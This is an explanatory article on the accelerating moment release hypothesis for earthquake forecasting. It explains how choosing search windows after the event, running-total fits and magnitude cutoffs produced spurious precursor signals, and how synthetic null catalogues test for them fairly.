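# Why tuned retrospective tests overstate forecasting skill: accelerating moment release and synthetic null catalogues

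## What is accelerating moment release, and how was it measured?

Accelerating moment release, or AMR, is a proposed warning sign of large earthquakes. The hypothesis is that small and moderate earthquakes across a wide region release energy at a growing rate in the years before a large one, so that a running total of the release curves upward toward the date of the large shock. The idea attracted a good deal of work, including the hundred articles from 1988 to 2010 on which Mignan (2018) trained text classifiers in *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus*. Bowman, Ouillon and colleagues (1998) reported the best-known evidence in *An Observational Test of the Critical Earthquake Concept*, where they found the pattern before all eight large Californian earthquakes in their sample. Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael (2008) later overturned that result in *Improved tests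 reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant*.

### Earthquake catalogues

AMR is measured from a catalogue, a list of earthquakes with their times, places and magnitudes. Magnitude, M, is a logarithmic measure of size. A standard formula for converting it to energy, E, in joules is log₁₀ E = 4.8 + 1.5M. An increase of one unit in magnitude therefore means about 32 times as much energy, and an increase of two units means 1,000 times as much.

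Small earthquakes far outnumber large ones, and in fairly steady proportions. The Gutenberg-Richter law relates the number N of earthquakes of magnitude M or greater to magnitude by log₁₀ N = a − bM, where a reflects how active the region is and b is usually close to 1. If b is 1, a region with one earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in a decade will have about ten of magnitude 5 or more and a hundred of magnitude 4 or more.

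Instruments miss small earthquakes, so seismologists call a catalogue complete only above the magnitude at which they trust it to include every earthquake. That threshold falls as networks improve. In California, according to Hardebeck and colleagues, seismologists began determining magnitudes routinely and consistently in 1932 in the south and in 1948 in the north. Before then the statewide threshold was above magnitude 6, but since 1950 it has been about magnitude 4. As a catalogue becomes more complete, it lists more earthquakes even if seismic activity has not changed, and this increase can be mistaken for acceleration.

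Earthquakes also cluster. A large shock, the mainshock, triggers aftershocks nearby, and their rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, a pattern known as Omori's law. After a hundred aftershocks on the first day, one would expect about ten on the tenth day and one on the hundredth. *Statistical Physics Approaches to Seismicity* (Sornette and Werner, 2008), a review of the field, lists several further regularities. Bigger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks, aftershocks trigger aftershocks of their own, and no physical property seems to distinguish an aftershock from any other earthquake. Occasionally a triggered earthquake is larger than the one that triggered it. Seismologists then relabel the earlier one a foreshock, which they can do only after the larger one has happened.

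### Three ways to test a forecast

Seismologists reserve "prediction" for a statement of when, where and how large an earthquake will be. A forecast gives a probability for a stated region, period and magnitude range. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of testing predictions and forecasts, which differ in what the analyst could have known.

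In a retrospective test, the analyst evaluates a method on past earthquakes, already knowing the outcomes, and may unintentionally tailor the method to them. A pseudo-prospective test also uses past earthquakes, but each forecast may use only data from before the period it covers. For instance, the experiment in *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) steps through 244 consecutive 30-day periods from January 2000 to January 2020 and refits every model before each one, using only earlier earthquakes. This keeps later data out of the fitting, but an analyst who knows what happened in 2010 may still have chosen the type of model with 2010 in mind. Perhaps for this reason, *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025) treats such experiments as preparation for, or a complement to, prospective experiments.

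A true test of forecasting is prospective, meaning that forecasters submit their forecasts before the earthquakes occur. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes an early one, in which competing teams forecast California's seismicity for 2006 to 2011 using data that ended before 2006. The same forecasts can be tested both prospectively and retrospectively. Modellers submitted eighteen five-year forecasts for Italy to a prospective experiment that began on 1 August 2009, and *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports how those forecasts performed on older Italian catalogues. It qualifies the retrospective scores by noting that every forecast already relied in some way on past observations.

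The founding evidence for AMR was almost entirely retrospective. There was one partial exception, a calculation from 1988.

### From creeping rock to San Francisco Bay

Rock, soil or metal under a steady load slowly deforms, or creeps, and the creep speeds up just before the material breaks. David Varnes of the US Geological Survey found that the creep rate in this last stage often varies as an inverse power of the time remaining until failure. He then applied the rule to earthquakes, treating the mainshock as the failure. In 1988 he fitted it to the northern Californian earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above since 1927 and got a failure time of 1996.

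The Loma Prieta earthquake struck south of San Francisco on 18 October 1989. Bufe and Varnes (1990), in *Time-to-Failure Analysis of Seismicity Preceding the 1989 Loma Prieta Earthquake*, then refitted the same data with a proper optimisation routine. The best-fitting date moved to the start of 1990, less than three months from the true one, and the fit implied a magnitude of 6.83, against a measured 6.9. Varnes had drawn the region before the earthquake, but this date was calculated after it. When they repeated the fit with one more year of earthquakes, the date moved to the middle of 1991. They acknowledged this sensitivity and called the choice of time window "somewhat arbitrary".

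In symbols, the rule makes the rate of release equal to k/(t_c − t)ⁿ, where t_c is the time of the mainshock. Adding up the release over time gives

ε(t) = A + B(t_c − t)ᵐ, with m = 1 − n and B negative.

When m is between 0 and 1, the rate becomes infinite at t_c but the total stays finite and reaches A. One curve can therefore give both the mainshock's date, t_c, and its magnitude, which is calculated from the difference between A and the last recorded total.

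The total ε is the Benioff strain, the sum of the square roots of the earthquakes' energies. (The hypothesis takes its name from seismic moment, a related measure of size computed from the area and slip of the fault.) The square root is a compromise, because a few of the largest earthquakes dominate a plain sum of energy and the smallest dominate a count. Bufe and Varnes preferred it because it worked, whereas counts rarely gave a definite date and sums of moment gave dates that were consistently late.

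They also pointed out that the total strain, calculated from the square root of energy, grows without limit as smaller earthquakes are included. One magnitude unit down, there are about ten times as many earthquakes, each with a bit less than a fifth of the square-root energy, so the smaller class adds nearly twice as much strain as the larger. The analyst therefore has to choose a minimum magnitude, and their rule of thumb was about two units below the mainshock.

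Bufe and Varnes (1993), in *Predictive modeling of the seismic cycle of the greater San Francisco Bay*, extended the analysis to the region's whole cycle of large earthquakes, which they estimated at 269 ± 50 years. They concluded that it should have been possible to predict the Loma Prieta earthquake's date to within two years and its magnitude to within half a unit, but not its location.

### Why a regional build-up seemed plausible

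Sornette and Sammis (1995), in *Complex Critical Exponents from Renormalization Group Theory of Earthquakes*, used statistical physics to justify applying a formula from creep experiments to a region hundreds of kilometres across. They treated a large earthquake as a critical point, a threshold at which a material changes state all at once. Near such a threshold, distant parts of a system begin to act together. In a magnet nearing its critical temperature, for example, patches of aligned atoms grow until they span the whole piece. Quantities that measure the approach to a critical point tend to follow power laws, and the accelerating curve is a power law in the time remaining before the earthquake.

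In Bowman and colleagues' account, stress across the region is patchy soon after a great earthquake, so a rupture that starts in a highly stressed spot soon reaches its edge and stops. Each of these modest earthquakes transfers stress to neighbouring areas and evens out the field over longer distances. Later ruptures meet fewer barriers and grow larger. Eventually the stress is high and continuous across the whole fault network, and one rupture can run through it. Moderate earthquakes should therefore become increasingly frequent toward the end of the cycle, over an area much wider than the fault that finally breaks. The width mattered because the reported precursors were too far from their mainshocks for ordinary elastic forces to connect them.

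Other researchers gave a more mechanical explanation. A large earthquake relaxes the crust around it and leaves a "stress shadow" in which few earthquakes occur. As the tectonic plates keep moving, the shadow shrinks and earthquakes return to the area it covered. Guilhem, Bürgmann and colleagues (2013), in *Testing the accelerating moment release (AMR) hypothesis in areas of high stress*, explain that on this account AMR results from the old shadow wearing off before the next large earthquake.

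Accelerating moment release also had support at smaller scales. Amitrano and Helmstetter (2006) simulated a block of many elements, each of which weakens as it is damaged, and found that the strain rate rose as a power law before the block failed. *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes* (Bell, Greenhough and colleagues, 2011) discusses similar models for the acceleration before rock failure in the laboratory and before some volcanic eruptions.

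So the hypothesis was reasonable to test, but a good fit would not have shown which mechanism was at work because, as Sornette and Werner note, quite different processes can produce the same accelerating law. Bowman and colleagues wrote that a failure to find acceleration before their mainshocks would invalidate the critical-point version. But they also allowed that a large earthquake might occur without acceleration if its region had been in the critical state all along, and that acceleration might occur without a large earthquake if nothing had yet triggered one. The second allowance makes it hard to count a false alarm against the theory.

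### The procedure

Earlier papers had examined earthquakes one at a time, and Bowman and colleagues worried that researchers had picked those cases because an acceleration was visible. They therefore studied all eight earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 or more since 1950 between latitudes 32° and 40° north in California. For each, they drew a small circle around the epicentre (the point on the surface above where the rupture began) and enlarged it step by step, repeating the same calculation at each size.

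The analyst takes the earthquakes inside the circle that precede the mainshock and exceed the magnitude cutoff, and adds up their Benioff strain in order of time. This gives a total that rises in steps. The analyst fits the curve A + B(t_c − t)ᵐ to this total, and also a straight line, which represents steady activity. The date and size of the mainshock are already known, so t_c and A are fixed, and A includes the mainshock's own contribution. The curve's remaining parameters are B, which must be negative, and m, which must lie between 0 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the curve is too close to a straight line to tell apart from one.

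Fixing A affected the results. When Bowman and colleagues let both A and m vary for the 1952 Kern County earthquake, the best radius increased from 325 to about 800 km and m rose to around 1.5, which describes a slowdown. Raising the magnitude cutoff restored the original result. The fit for the 1992 Landers earthquake also switched to a slowdown, but they had too few earthquakes there to try a higher cutoff. They concluded that the catalogues were too sparse to support so many free parameters.

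The two fits are then compared through the C value:

C = (root-mean-square misfit of the power law) / (root-mean-square misfit of the straight line).

A value well below 1 means that the accelerating curve fits the data much better than the line does. Steady activity gives a value near 1 or slightly above it, and a slowdown gives a much larger one.

As an invented example, suppose a mainshock strikes in year 16 and brings the total strain to 10 in arbitrary units, so A = 10. Four earlier readings of the total appear below, with the values from the best-fitting straight line and from a power law with m = 0.5 and B = −2.

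| Year | Strain so far | Power law | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 15 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

The power law misses the readings by 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The mean squared miss is 0.06, and its square root is about 0.245. The same calculation for the line gives 0.54. C is 0.245/0.54, or about 0.45, so this circle would count as a clear case of AMR.

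A slightly larger circle might also take in one burst of earthquakes, worth 2 units of strain, at some time between year 0 and year 7. The readings would then be 2.2, 5.6, 8.2 and 10.0, and A would be 12. These points lie almost exactly on a straight line, so C is about 2.2 even with the best permitted m. The procedure therefore keeps the smaller circle, and the reported C is 0.45.

The Kern County mainshock had a magnitude of 7.5, so the cutoff was 5.5, and the record began in 1910. Circles of less than 200 km held too few earthquakes for a meaningful fit. C was lowest at 325 km. The pattern weakened in larger circles, and by 600 km the strain was rising in essentially a straight line, as it was for California as a whole. Bowman and colleagues took 325 km as the radius of the "critical region", the part of the crust involved in the build-up to the earthquake.

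### Eight out of eight

All eight mainshocks had a C value of 0.7 or less at the best radius. Bowman and colleagues introduced 0.7 as a threshold, a level none of the eight had exceeded, when they ran their own significance test on random catalogues. Later researchers sometimes set a stricter threshold, as low as 0.5. The radii and exponents below come from the 1998 paper, and the time periods come from the list that Hardebeck and colleagues compiled from it.

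| Mainshock | Magnitude | Radius (km) | Period (years) | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kern County, 1952 | 7.5 | 325 | 42 | 0.30 |
| Borrego Mountain, 1968 | 6.5 | 240 | 10 | 0.55 |
| San Fernando, 1971 | 6.6 | 100 | 4 | 0.13 |
| Coalinga, 1983 | 6.7 | 175 | 3 | 0.18 |
| Superstition Hills, 1987 | 6.6 | 275 | 6 | 0.43 |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 7.0 | 200 | 79 | 0.28 |
| Landers, 1992 | 7.3 | 150 | 22 | 0.18 |
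| Northridge, 1994 | 6.7 | 73 | 2 | 0.10 |

Bowman and colleagues saw further support in how the radius varied with magnitude. Among the eight mainshocks, larger ones tended only weakly to have larger radii. They then added four earthquakes from outside the sample, ranging from a magnitude 4.8 shock near the Virgin Islands, with a best radius of 24 km, to the magnitude 8.6 Assam earthquake of 1950, with a best radius of 900 km. Across all twelve, the radius grew roughly threefold for each unit of magnitude, about what they expected if the size of the fault network sets the size of the critical region.

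The procedure was more systematic than earlier ones, but it did not fix the search window, which is the time period, region and magnitude range used to select earthquakes. The radius was free to vary by design. The magnitude cutoff was two units below the mainshock's magnitude, except where Bowman and colleagues judged the catalogue complete to a lower level and moved the cutoff. The minimum of four earthquakes was also a judgement. Bowman later suggested a minimum of ten to Hardebeck and colleagues, because very small samples might give low C values by chance.

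The 1998 paper gives no rule for choosing the time period. Hardebeck and colleagues presumed that the start dates, like the radii, had been chosen to make the acceleration as strong as possible. The record starts in 1910 for Kern County and Loma Prieta, and in 1958 or later for the other six. Loma Prieta and Northridge differ by only 0.3 in magnitude, but the window is 79 years and 200 km for Loma Prieta and two years and 73 km for Northridge.

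## How does choosing the window after the event create a signal?

Over any few years, earthquake activity rises in some places and falls in others, and a large earthquake will sometimes strike soon after an unrelated rise. An analyst who examines one region over one period will seldom find such a coincidence, but trying many regions and periods and keeping the combination with the clearest rise will often produce one. This practice is called tuning, and its effect depends on how many search windows the analyst tries and how much they overlap.

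### The arithmetic of repeated looks

Suppose that the activity before a mainshock is random, and that any one search window has a probability p of passing the test by chance. It then has a probability 1 − p of failing. If the analyst tries k windows that have no earthquakes in common, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the probability that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

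With the conventional threshold of p = 0.05, the figures rise quickly:

| Independent windows tried | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

At a threshold of p = 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive reaches 50% at about 13.5 independent windows. A stricter threshold of p = 0.01 only raises that number to 69.

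A search for accelerating moment release (AMR) can try thousands of windows. When Hardebeck and colleagues turned the 1998 procedure into a computer routine, they varied the radius from 20 to 1,000 km in steps of 20 km, and the start date from the beginning of the catalogue to the year before the mainshock in steps of one year. For the 1992 Landers earthquake, in a catalogue that begins in 1950, that gives 50 radii and 42 start years, or 2,100 windows. If the windows were independent and each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, about 105 would pass.

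The windows overlap heavily. If earthquakes are evenly spread, 81% of those in a 200 km circle also lie in the 180 km circle inside it. Moving the start date from 1970 to 1971 removes one year out of 22. Neighbouring windows therefore tend to pass or fail together, and the effective number of independent tests is much smaller than 2,100. No general formula gives that number, because it depends on the threshold and on how strongly the earthquakes cluster.

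To find how many independent tests the search amounts to, the analyst has to generate many random catalogues, search each one over the whole grid, and count how often the best window passes. As an invented example, suppose a single window chosen in advance passes in 5% of the random catalogues, and the best window on the grid passes in 60%. Since 1 − 0.95¹⁸ is about 0.60, searching the 2,100 windows would be equivalent to about 18 independent tests.

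Matthews and Reasenberg (1988) had already solved a similar problem for changes in the earthquake rate in *Statistical methods for investigating quiescence and other temporal seismicity patterns*. They wanted to test for quiescence, an interval in which earthquakes become unusually rare. They scored each interval by how many standard deviations its earthquake count was above or below the count expected from a constant rate. An interval chosen in advance scores below −1.28 one time in ten if the rate is constant. They then simulated 10,000 random records and found the lowest score in each by trying every start and end point on a grid of 300 steps. To keep false alarms at one in ten, they had to lower the threshold to −3.84.

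An interval chosen in advance would score that low only about once in 16,000 tries. Based on these figures, searching some 45,000 overlapping intervals is equivalent to making roughly 1,700 independent tries at that threshold. This number is far below 45,000 because the intervals overlap, but it is still very large.

One example uses a single data set of 575 event times drawn at random from a constant rate. The quietest interval scored −2.32. If someone had picked that interval beforehand, a score that low would have had a probability of about 1% and counted as significant. But it was not unusual for the lowest score in a search of the whole record.

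Similarly, nearly half of the random catalogues in the 1998 AMR study passed when Bowman and colleagues tuned only the radius.

### Hindsight as a statistical bias

The Bologna geophysicist Francesco Mulargia described the general problem in two papers. In *Retrospective correlation*, Mulargia (1997) pointed out that researchers who search old data for a link between two processes usually hope to find one, and they adjust their parameters until it appears. The usual significance calculation is valid only for parameters fixed in advance, so it overstates the significance of the result. Mulargia derived a formula for the bias in one special case and checked it by simulation. Correlations that had looked highly significant could turn out not to be significant.

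*Retrospective selection bias (or the benefit of hindsight)* (Mulargia, 2001) calls such studies "fishing expeditions" and notes that researchers do not always select the data consciously. This makes it harder to count the windows an analyst considered. An analyst may draw a single circle, like the plot and stop. If a poor plot would have led to a second circle, the procedure still gave chance more than one opportunity to produce a signal, even though the analyst remembers and reports only one window.

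Mulargia considered three ways to separate real effects from artefacts. The most direct is to identify every choice the researcher optimised and correct for it, but this works fully only in particular cases. *Pre Seismic Quiescence and Dynamical Regime Transitions in the Japan and Chile* (2026), a recent attempt, tests for quiescence at twelve time lags around large earthquakes and adjusts the significance levels for all twelve. Any other setting the researchers tuned would need the same correction. The correction is harder for AMR because nobody can say how many start dates Bowman and colleagues considered.

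Another approach is to dismiss every anomaly found in hindsight unless it is extremely unlikely to arise by chance, for instance beyond six standard deviations. A random result exceeds that level about once in a billion tries, so a search would need some 700 million independent tries to have an even chance of producing a false signal, and few searches are that large. Mulargia acknowledged that the rule would also discard some real and important anomalies. Earthquake precursors, if they exist, may well be only moderately strong.

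For small samples, Mulargia preferred learning the parameters from one set of data and testing them on another that is effectively independent. In geophysics, collecting the second set can take a long time. The eight mainshocks in the 1998 sample struck between 1952 and 1994, so another eight would take about four decades at the same pace.

### Acceleration and deceleration before the same earthquakes

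Tuning can distort the result most when small changes in the window change it greatly. Hardebeck and colleagues plotted C against radius for the Landers earthquake, using all earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more since 1970, the start date that had given the lowest C. C rose and fell sharply as the radius increased. Each enlargement brings in new clusters of earthquakes, which strengthen the apparent acceleration if they occurred near the end of the period and weaken it if they occurred near the beginning.

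These jumps are hard to reconcile with the theory. If stress builds up over a region hundreds of kilometres across, adding 20 km to the radius or slightly changing the start date should not affect the acceleration much. Bowman and colleagues expected the pattern to fade outside the critical region, but a gradual fade would not produce abrupt changes between one circle and the next. Hardebeck and colleagues concluded that the search was picking out local clusters that happened to add up to a rising curve.

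The best window also changes with the search method. For the Northridge earthquake, the automated search replaced the published window of 73 km and two years with one of 380 km and 38 years. For Landers, it reduced the radius from 150 km to 40 km. If the best window corresponds to a physical region, two reasonable searches should find roughly the same one.

Hardebeck and colleagues then followed a suggestion from the seismologist Ross Stein and searched for the opposite pattern, a deceleration, before the same eight mainshocks in the same catalogue. They changed the fit by requiring the exponent m to be at least 1, so that the curve would flatten with time, and by letting A vary, because a curve forced to end at a total that includes the mainshock cannot flatten. They found a deceleration before all eight, each with C below 0.7. The table gives the best windows from both searches.

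| Mainshock | Acceleration: radius, period | Deceleration: radius, period |
|---|---|---|
| Kern County, 1952 | 360 km, 42 years | 720 km, 14 years |
| Borrego Mountain, 1968 | 280 km, 9 years | 800 km, 15 years |
| San Fernando, 1971 | 140 km, 9 years | 420 km, 21 years |
| Coalinga, 1983 | 180 km, 4 years | 140 km, 12 years |
| Superstition Hills, 1987 | 100 km, 7 years | 160 km, 9 years |
| Loma Prieta, 1989 | 60 km, 79 years | 300 km, 7 years |
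| Landers, 1992 | 40 km, 44 years | 120 km, 49 years |
| Northridge, 1994 | 380 km, 38 years | 120 km, 6 years |

In the San Fernando case, the analyst's choice of start date determines whether earthquake activity appears to accelerate or decelerate. Few earthquakes occurred in the area between 1956 and 1968, so a window that opens during those years starts flat and then rises, which looks like acceleration. If the window opens in 1950 instead, it starts with normal activity and then flattens, which looks like deceleration.

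Hardebeck and colleagues thought it implausible that activity in the same region was speeding up and slowing down at once, and they saw no sign that the accelerating and decelerating patterns belonged to different scales of distance or time. In six of the eight cases the decelerating circle is the larger one, which would fit a wide region going quiet while its core becomes more active. But at Coalinga and Northridge it is the smaller, and the periods follow no consistent order.

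A decelerating curve gets a low C somewhat more easily than an accelerating one. With A free, it has an extra adjustable parameter. It also includes the straight line as a special case (m = 1), so C cannot rise above 1 in that search, whereas it can in the search for acceleration. Still, a value of 0.7 means that the curve has less than half the squared misfit of the line, and all eight mainshocks reached it. Hardebeck and colleagues were showing that a score of eight out of eight, after this much searching, is weak evidence for either pattern, and were not proposing deceleration as a precursor.

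Both searches gave a similar result when extended to every earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in California and Nevada since 1950. Clear decelerations were nearly as common as clear accelerations, and many mainshocks had both, depending on the window.

### Two earthquakes before Sumatra

The magnitude 9.3 earthquake off Sumatra in December 2004 seemed to offer independent support for AMR. Two research groups reported that moment release had accelerated before it, beginning around 1980. Hardebeck and colleagues searched the global catalogue from 1965 to 2004 for earthquakes no deeper than 40 km and found the same acceleration, but they also found a deceleration beginning around 2000. Both patterns had C values below 0.7.

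Much of the difference came from two magnitude 7.9 earthquakes in June 2000, one in Sumatra and one in the Indian Ocean. One magnitude 7.9 earthquake adds as much Benioff strain as 63 of magnitude 5.5. In a window that starts in 1980, the two earthquakes come about four-fifths of the way through and bend the end of the curve upward. If the window starts just before them instead, the curve rises steeply at the beginning and everything after looks like a slowdown.

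The two windows contained similarly large numbers of earthquakes. With a magnitude cutoff of 4.5, the acceleration fitted somewhat better than the deceleration, but the catalogue is incomplete at that level, and improving detection can mimic acceleration. With a cutoff of 5.5, where the catalogue is more complete, the two C values were closer together.

### The magnitude cutoff

The magnitude cutoff is a third setting to tune, alongside region and period. Trying five cutoffs on the Landers grid would raise the number of windows from 2,100 to 10,500. Hardebeck and colleagues could not automate the case-by-case adjustments made in the 1998 paper, so they kept the cutoff two magnitude units below each mainshock.

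Even without tuning, a cutoff tied to the mainshock can make the region of acceleration appear to grow with the size of the coming earthquake. That growth was one of the more persuasive findings of the 1998 paper, because a larger rupture might well need a larger area of preparation. Bowman and colleagues reported that the radius roughly tripled with each unit of magnitude, which is a slope of about one half when the logarithm of the radius is plotted against magnitude.

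Simple counting gives the same slope. Suppose that earthquakes are evenly spread over the map and that b, the slope of the Gutenberg-Richter law, is 1. The number of earthquakes above a cutoff M_c, within a radius R and over T years, is then proportional to

R² × T × 10^(−M_c).

If the cutoff is always two magnitude units below the mainshock, a mainshock one unit larger raises the cutoff by one unit and leaves a tenth as many earthquakes to plot. To keep the same number over the same period, the analyst needs ten times the area, which means √10, or about 3.2, times the radius. The logarithm of the radius therefore rises with magnitude at a slope of 0.5. The slope is a little lower if the analyst makes up some of the missing earthquakes by using a longer period instead. The best fit in the 1998 paper had a slope of 0.44.

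So the relation could arise simply because the method needs a certain number of earthquakes to draw a curve. Hardebeck and colleagues proposed this explanation and tested it by repeating the search for the eight Californian mainshocks with a fixed cutoff of magnitude 4. The best radius and period no longer increased with mainshock magnitude, and the fitted lines sloped very slightly downward. Fixed cutoffs between 3 and 4.5 gave similar results.

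Eight mainshocks spanning one unit of magnitude are weak evidence for any trend. Hardebeck and colleagues also left out the four earthquakes that Bowman and colleagues had added to widen the range, because they did not want their test to depend on how those four were picked. They therefore did not directly retest the wider relation, from magnitude 4.8 to 8.6. But the counting argument applies across that whole range and predicts roughly the slope found with the twelve earthquakes.

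A reliable rule linking the window to the magnitude would also remove the need for tuning, because the analyst could set the radius and period from the mainshock's size. A forecaster could then scan a region with the windows for magnitude 6.5, then 7, and so on. Hardebeck and colleagues set the windows this way for the eight mainshocks, taking the radius from the published rule and the period from a line fitted to the published periods. None of the eight had a C value below 0.7.

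The failure occurs because C is unstable. The best radii scatter widely around the rule, and the stated uncertainty in the radius included the predicted value for only two of the eight Californian earthquakes. Moving from the best radius to the predicted one brings other clusters into the circle or leaves some out, and the acceleration disappears. Larger earthquakes might still have a loose tendency to have larger regions, but a forecaster could not use that tendency to choose a window.

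### Why running totals make it worse

AMR studies fit their curves to a running total, and running totals produce trends even from random data. Each total includes all the earlier values, so a chance excess in one year remains in every later total. Greenhough, Bell and Main (2009), in *Comment on "Relationship between accelerating seismicity and quiescence"*, demonstrated this with a random walk, the running total of 1,000 independent random steps with an average of zero. The standard deviation grew from about 0.03 for one step to 1 for the total after 1,000 steps.

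The walk had no built-in trend, but parts of it looked like steady climbs or falls. Greenhough and colleagues picked out two of these stretches and fitted a straight line to each. The R² values, which measure the share of the variation that the line accounts for, were 0.84 and 0.92. In most applied work, fits this close would be taken for strong trends.

Cumulative Benioff strain differs from this walk because it can only rise. But AMR depends on how the total departs from a straight line, and those departures are subject to the same problem. The problem may even be more severe, because earthquakes add such unequal amounts of strain. A magnitude 6 earthquake adds as much as 32 earthquakes of magnitude 4, so one or two moderate shocks can determine the shape of a curve.

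Running totals also break a condition of ordinary least-squares fitting, which finds the most probable curve only if the residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve, are independent and normally distributed. In a running total, the residuals are strongly correlated. The random walk's values after 500 and 600 steps share their first 500 steps, so their correlation is 0.91. If the total lies above the fitted curve at one reading, it will probably lie above it at the next. Fifty readings therefore give much less information than fifty independent measurements.

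Greenhough and colleagues point out that a smaller misfit for the power law does not imply that a power law is the more likely underlying trend. This undermines the C value directly, because C is a ratio of two least-squares misfits. Rejecting a straight line also leaves many possible shapes besides a power law. In a simulated example from Matthews and Reasenberg, the rate of events dipped and recovered smoothly. Their test reported a significant quiet interval, although the record contained no distinct one.

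Fixing A, the final total including the mainshock, leaves the power law with two adjustable parameters, B and m, the same number as the line. It can also make the test stricter. If activity is steady until a very large mainshock strikes, the curve has to climb to a total far above the last reading, so it fits the earlier readings badly. But fixing A excludes deceleration from the start, and it uses the size of the mainshock, which a forecaster would not know.

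A better method is to fit a model to the times of the individual earthquakes. The model specifies a rate λ(t), the expected number of earthquakes per unit of time at each moment. Its likelihood is the probability density it assigns to the earthquakes that actually occurred. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, give the logarithm in the standard form

log L = Σ log λ(tᵢ) − ∫ λ(t) dt.

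The first term sums the logarithm of the model's rate at the time tᵢ of each earthquake, so it is large if the rate was high when earthquakes struck. The second term subtracts the total number of earthquakes the model expected. For a constant rate λ over a period T with N earthquakes, the formula reduces to N log λ − λT.

If ten earthquakes occur in ten years, one in the middle of each year, a steady rate of one per year gives a log-likelihood (log L) of −10. A rate proportional to 1/√(10 − t), which also produces ten earthquakes on average but accelerates toward a mainshock at year 10, gives about −12.1. The difference of 2.1 means the steady model makes these data about eight times as probable as the accelerating one. If the earthquakes instead bunch toward the end, at the times the accelerating model predicts, that model makes them about fifteen times as probable as the steady one. Each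 earthquake enters the sum once, at its own time, so an early burst does not carry over into later terms.

The calculation requires a model of how earthquakes are generated, which the AMR formula does not supply. The formula describes the total strain, which could accelerate because earthquakes become more frequent, larger, or both. In *Remarks on the accelerated moment release model*, Vere-Jones and colleagues (2001) argued that nobody could properly simulate, fit or forecast with the model without settling this, and proposed a family of versions that divide the increase between frequency and size in different proportions. They questioned whether the data could identify the parameter supposed to control the mainshock's size. Their simulations also showed that an AMR episode is hard to recognise from limited data, even when one is present.

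Real catalogues also need a model that allows for aftershocks, usually the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which every earthquake can trigger others. Greenhough and colleagues recommended fitting such a model by likelihood. If the analyst has removed the aftershocks, they recommended instead a model of independent earthquakes whose rate increases as a power law.

Neither removes the effect of tuning. Greenhough and colleagues warned that the fitted parameters remain sensitive to the choice of data. Likelihood fitting finds the most probable version of the model for the earthquakes in the window, but it cannot correct for how the analyst chose that window. A search over dates needs a separate correction. For example, researchers who use ETAS to look for a change in activity at an unknown date add a penalty for the search, and the penalty depends on the number of earthquakes.

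### Choosing which earthquakes to report

Researchers also introduce selection when they decide which mainshocks to study. An earthquake that followed an obvious build-up is more likely to become the subject of a paper than one that followed nothing unusual. Bowman and colleagues guarded against this in their 1998 paper by using a complete Californian sample. But they left out mainshocks in Nevada, although they used Nevada's smaller earthquakes in their searches, and they chose the four additional earthquakes individually.

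Such decisions can affect estimates of how often foreshocks occur. Published estimates for Southern California had varied widely. According to an editor's note in Eos, *Are we really seeing more foreshocks with enhanced catalogs*, Khan and colleagues (2025) cleared up the confusion by examining how the estimates depend on the mainshocks, the catalogue and the definition of a foreshock.

Studies of single earthquakes continue to appear. *Seismic quiescence and activation prior to the 2025 M8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (2025) uses ETAS fits with a change date, as described above, and reports both a decrease and an increase in activity before the mainshock. This method is much better than a least-squares fit to a running total. But if a quiet period, an active period or one followed by the other can each count as a precursor, finding one before any given earthquake becomes more likely.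 A single case cannot show how often the same patterns occur before other large earthquakes, or when no large earthquake follows.

In 1988 Paul Reasenberg and Mark Matthews looked for changes in the earthquake rate before 32 mainshocks of magnitude 5.3 or more in central California and Japan. They drew simple circles around the epicentres, used a significance threshold that allowed for the search over intervals, and reported every result. According to Hardebeck and colleagues, activity rose significantly before four of the mainshocks, fell significantly before three, and did not change significantly before the other 25.

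Seven of the 32 sequences could therefore have become published case studies, four supporting activation and three supporting quiescence. Random data would cross the threshold about one time in ten in each direction, so chance alone would produce about three rises and three falls in 32 sequences. Together, the results showed no consistent precursor.

Reasenberg and Matthews did not settle the case of AMR, because they counted earthquakes instead of adding up their strain, and their method worked best for sudden changes in rate. Hardebeck and colleagues thought the method should have caught clear examples of AMR but might have missed borderline ones, so they thought the hypothesis deserved its own test.

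## What must a synthetic catalogue contain to be a fair comparison?

To test AMR, an analyst has to find out how often the same search finds an acceleration when there is no precursor. The usual method is to simulate null catalogues, which contain earthquakes but no precursor, and search them exactly as the analyst searched the real catalogue. The comparison is fair only if the analyst has the same freedom in both searches and if the simulated earthquakes, apart from lacking a precursor, resemble real ones in every way that could affect the result.

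### The test as an algorithm

1. Write down the whole search: which earthquakes count as mainshocks, which radii, start dates and magnitude cutoffs to try, and a single number that measures how strong the result is. For AMR, that number could be the lowest C before one mainshock, or the count of mainshocks with a C of 0.7 or less.
2. Search the real catalogue and record the best result.
3. Simulate a catalogue with no precursor, covering the same region, period and range of magnitudes.
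4. Repeat the whole search on the simulated catalogue, with every choice open again, and record its best result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for instance until there are 999 simulated catalogues.
6. Count the simulated results that are at least as strong as the real one, and compute

p = (1 + number at least as strong as the real result) / (1 + number simulated).

If 80 of 999 simulated catalogues match or beat the real one, p is 81/1,000, or 0.081, and the analyst would not reject chance as an explanation at the usual threshold of 0.05. For p to be 0.05 or less, at most 49 simulated catalogues could match or beat the real one. Because every catalogue goes through the same search, the analyst doesn't have to work out how many independent tests the search amounts to.

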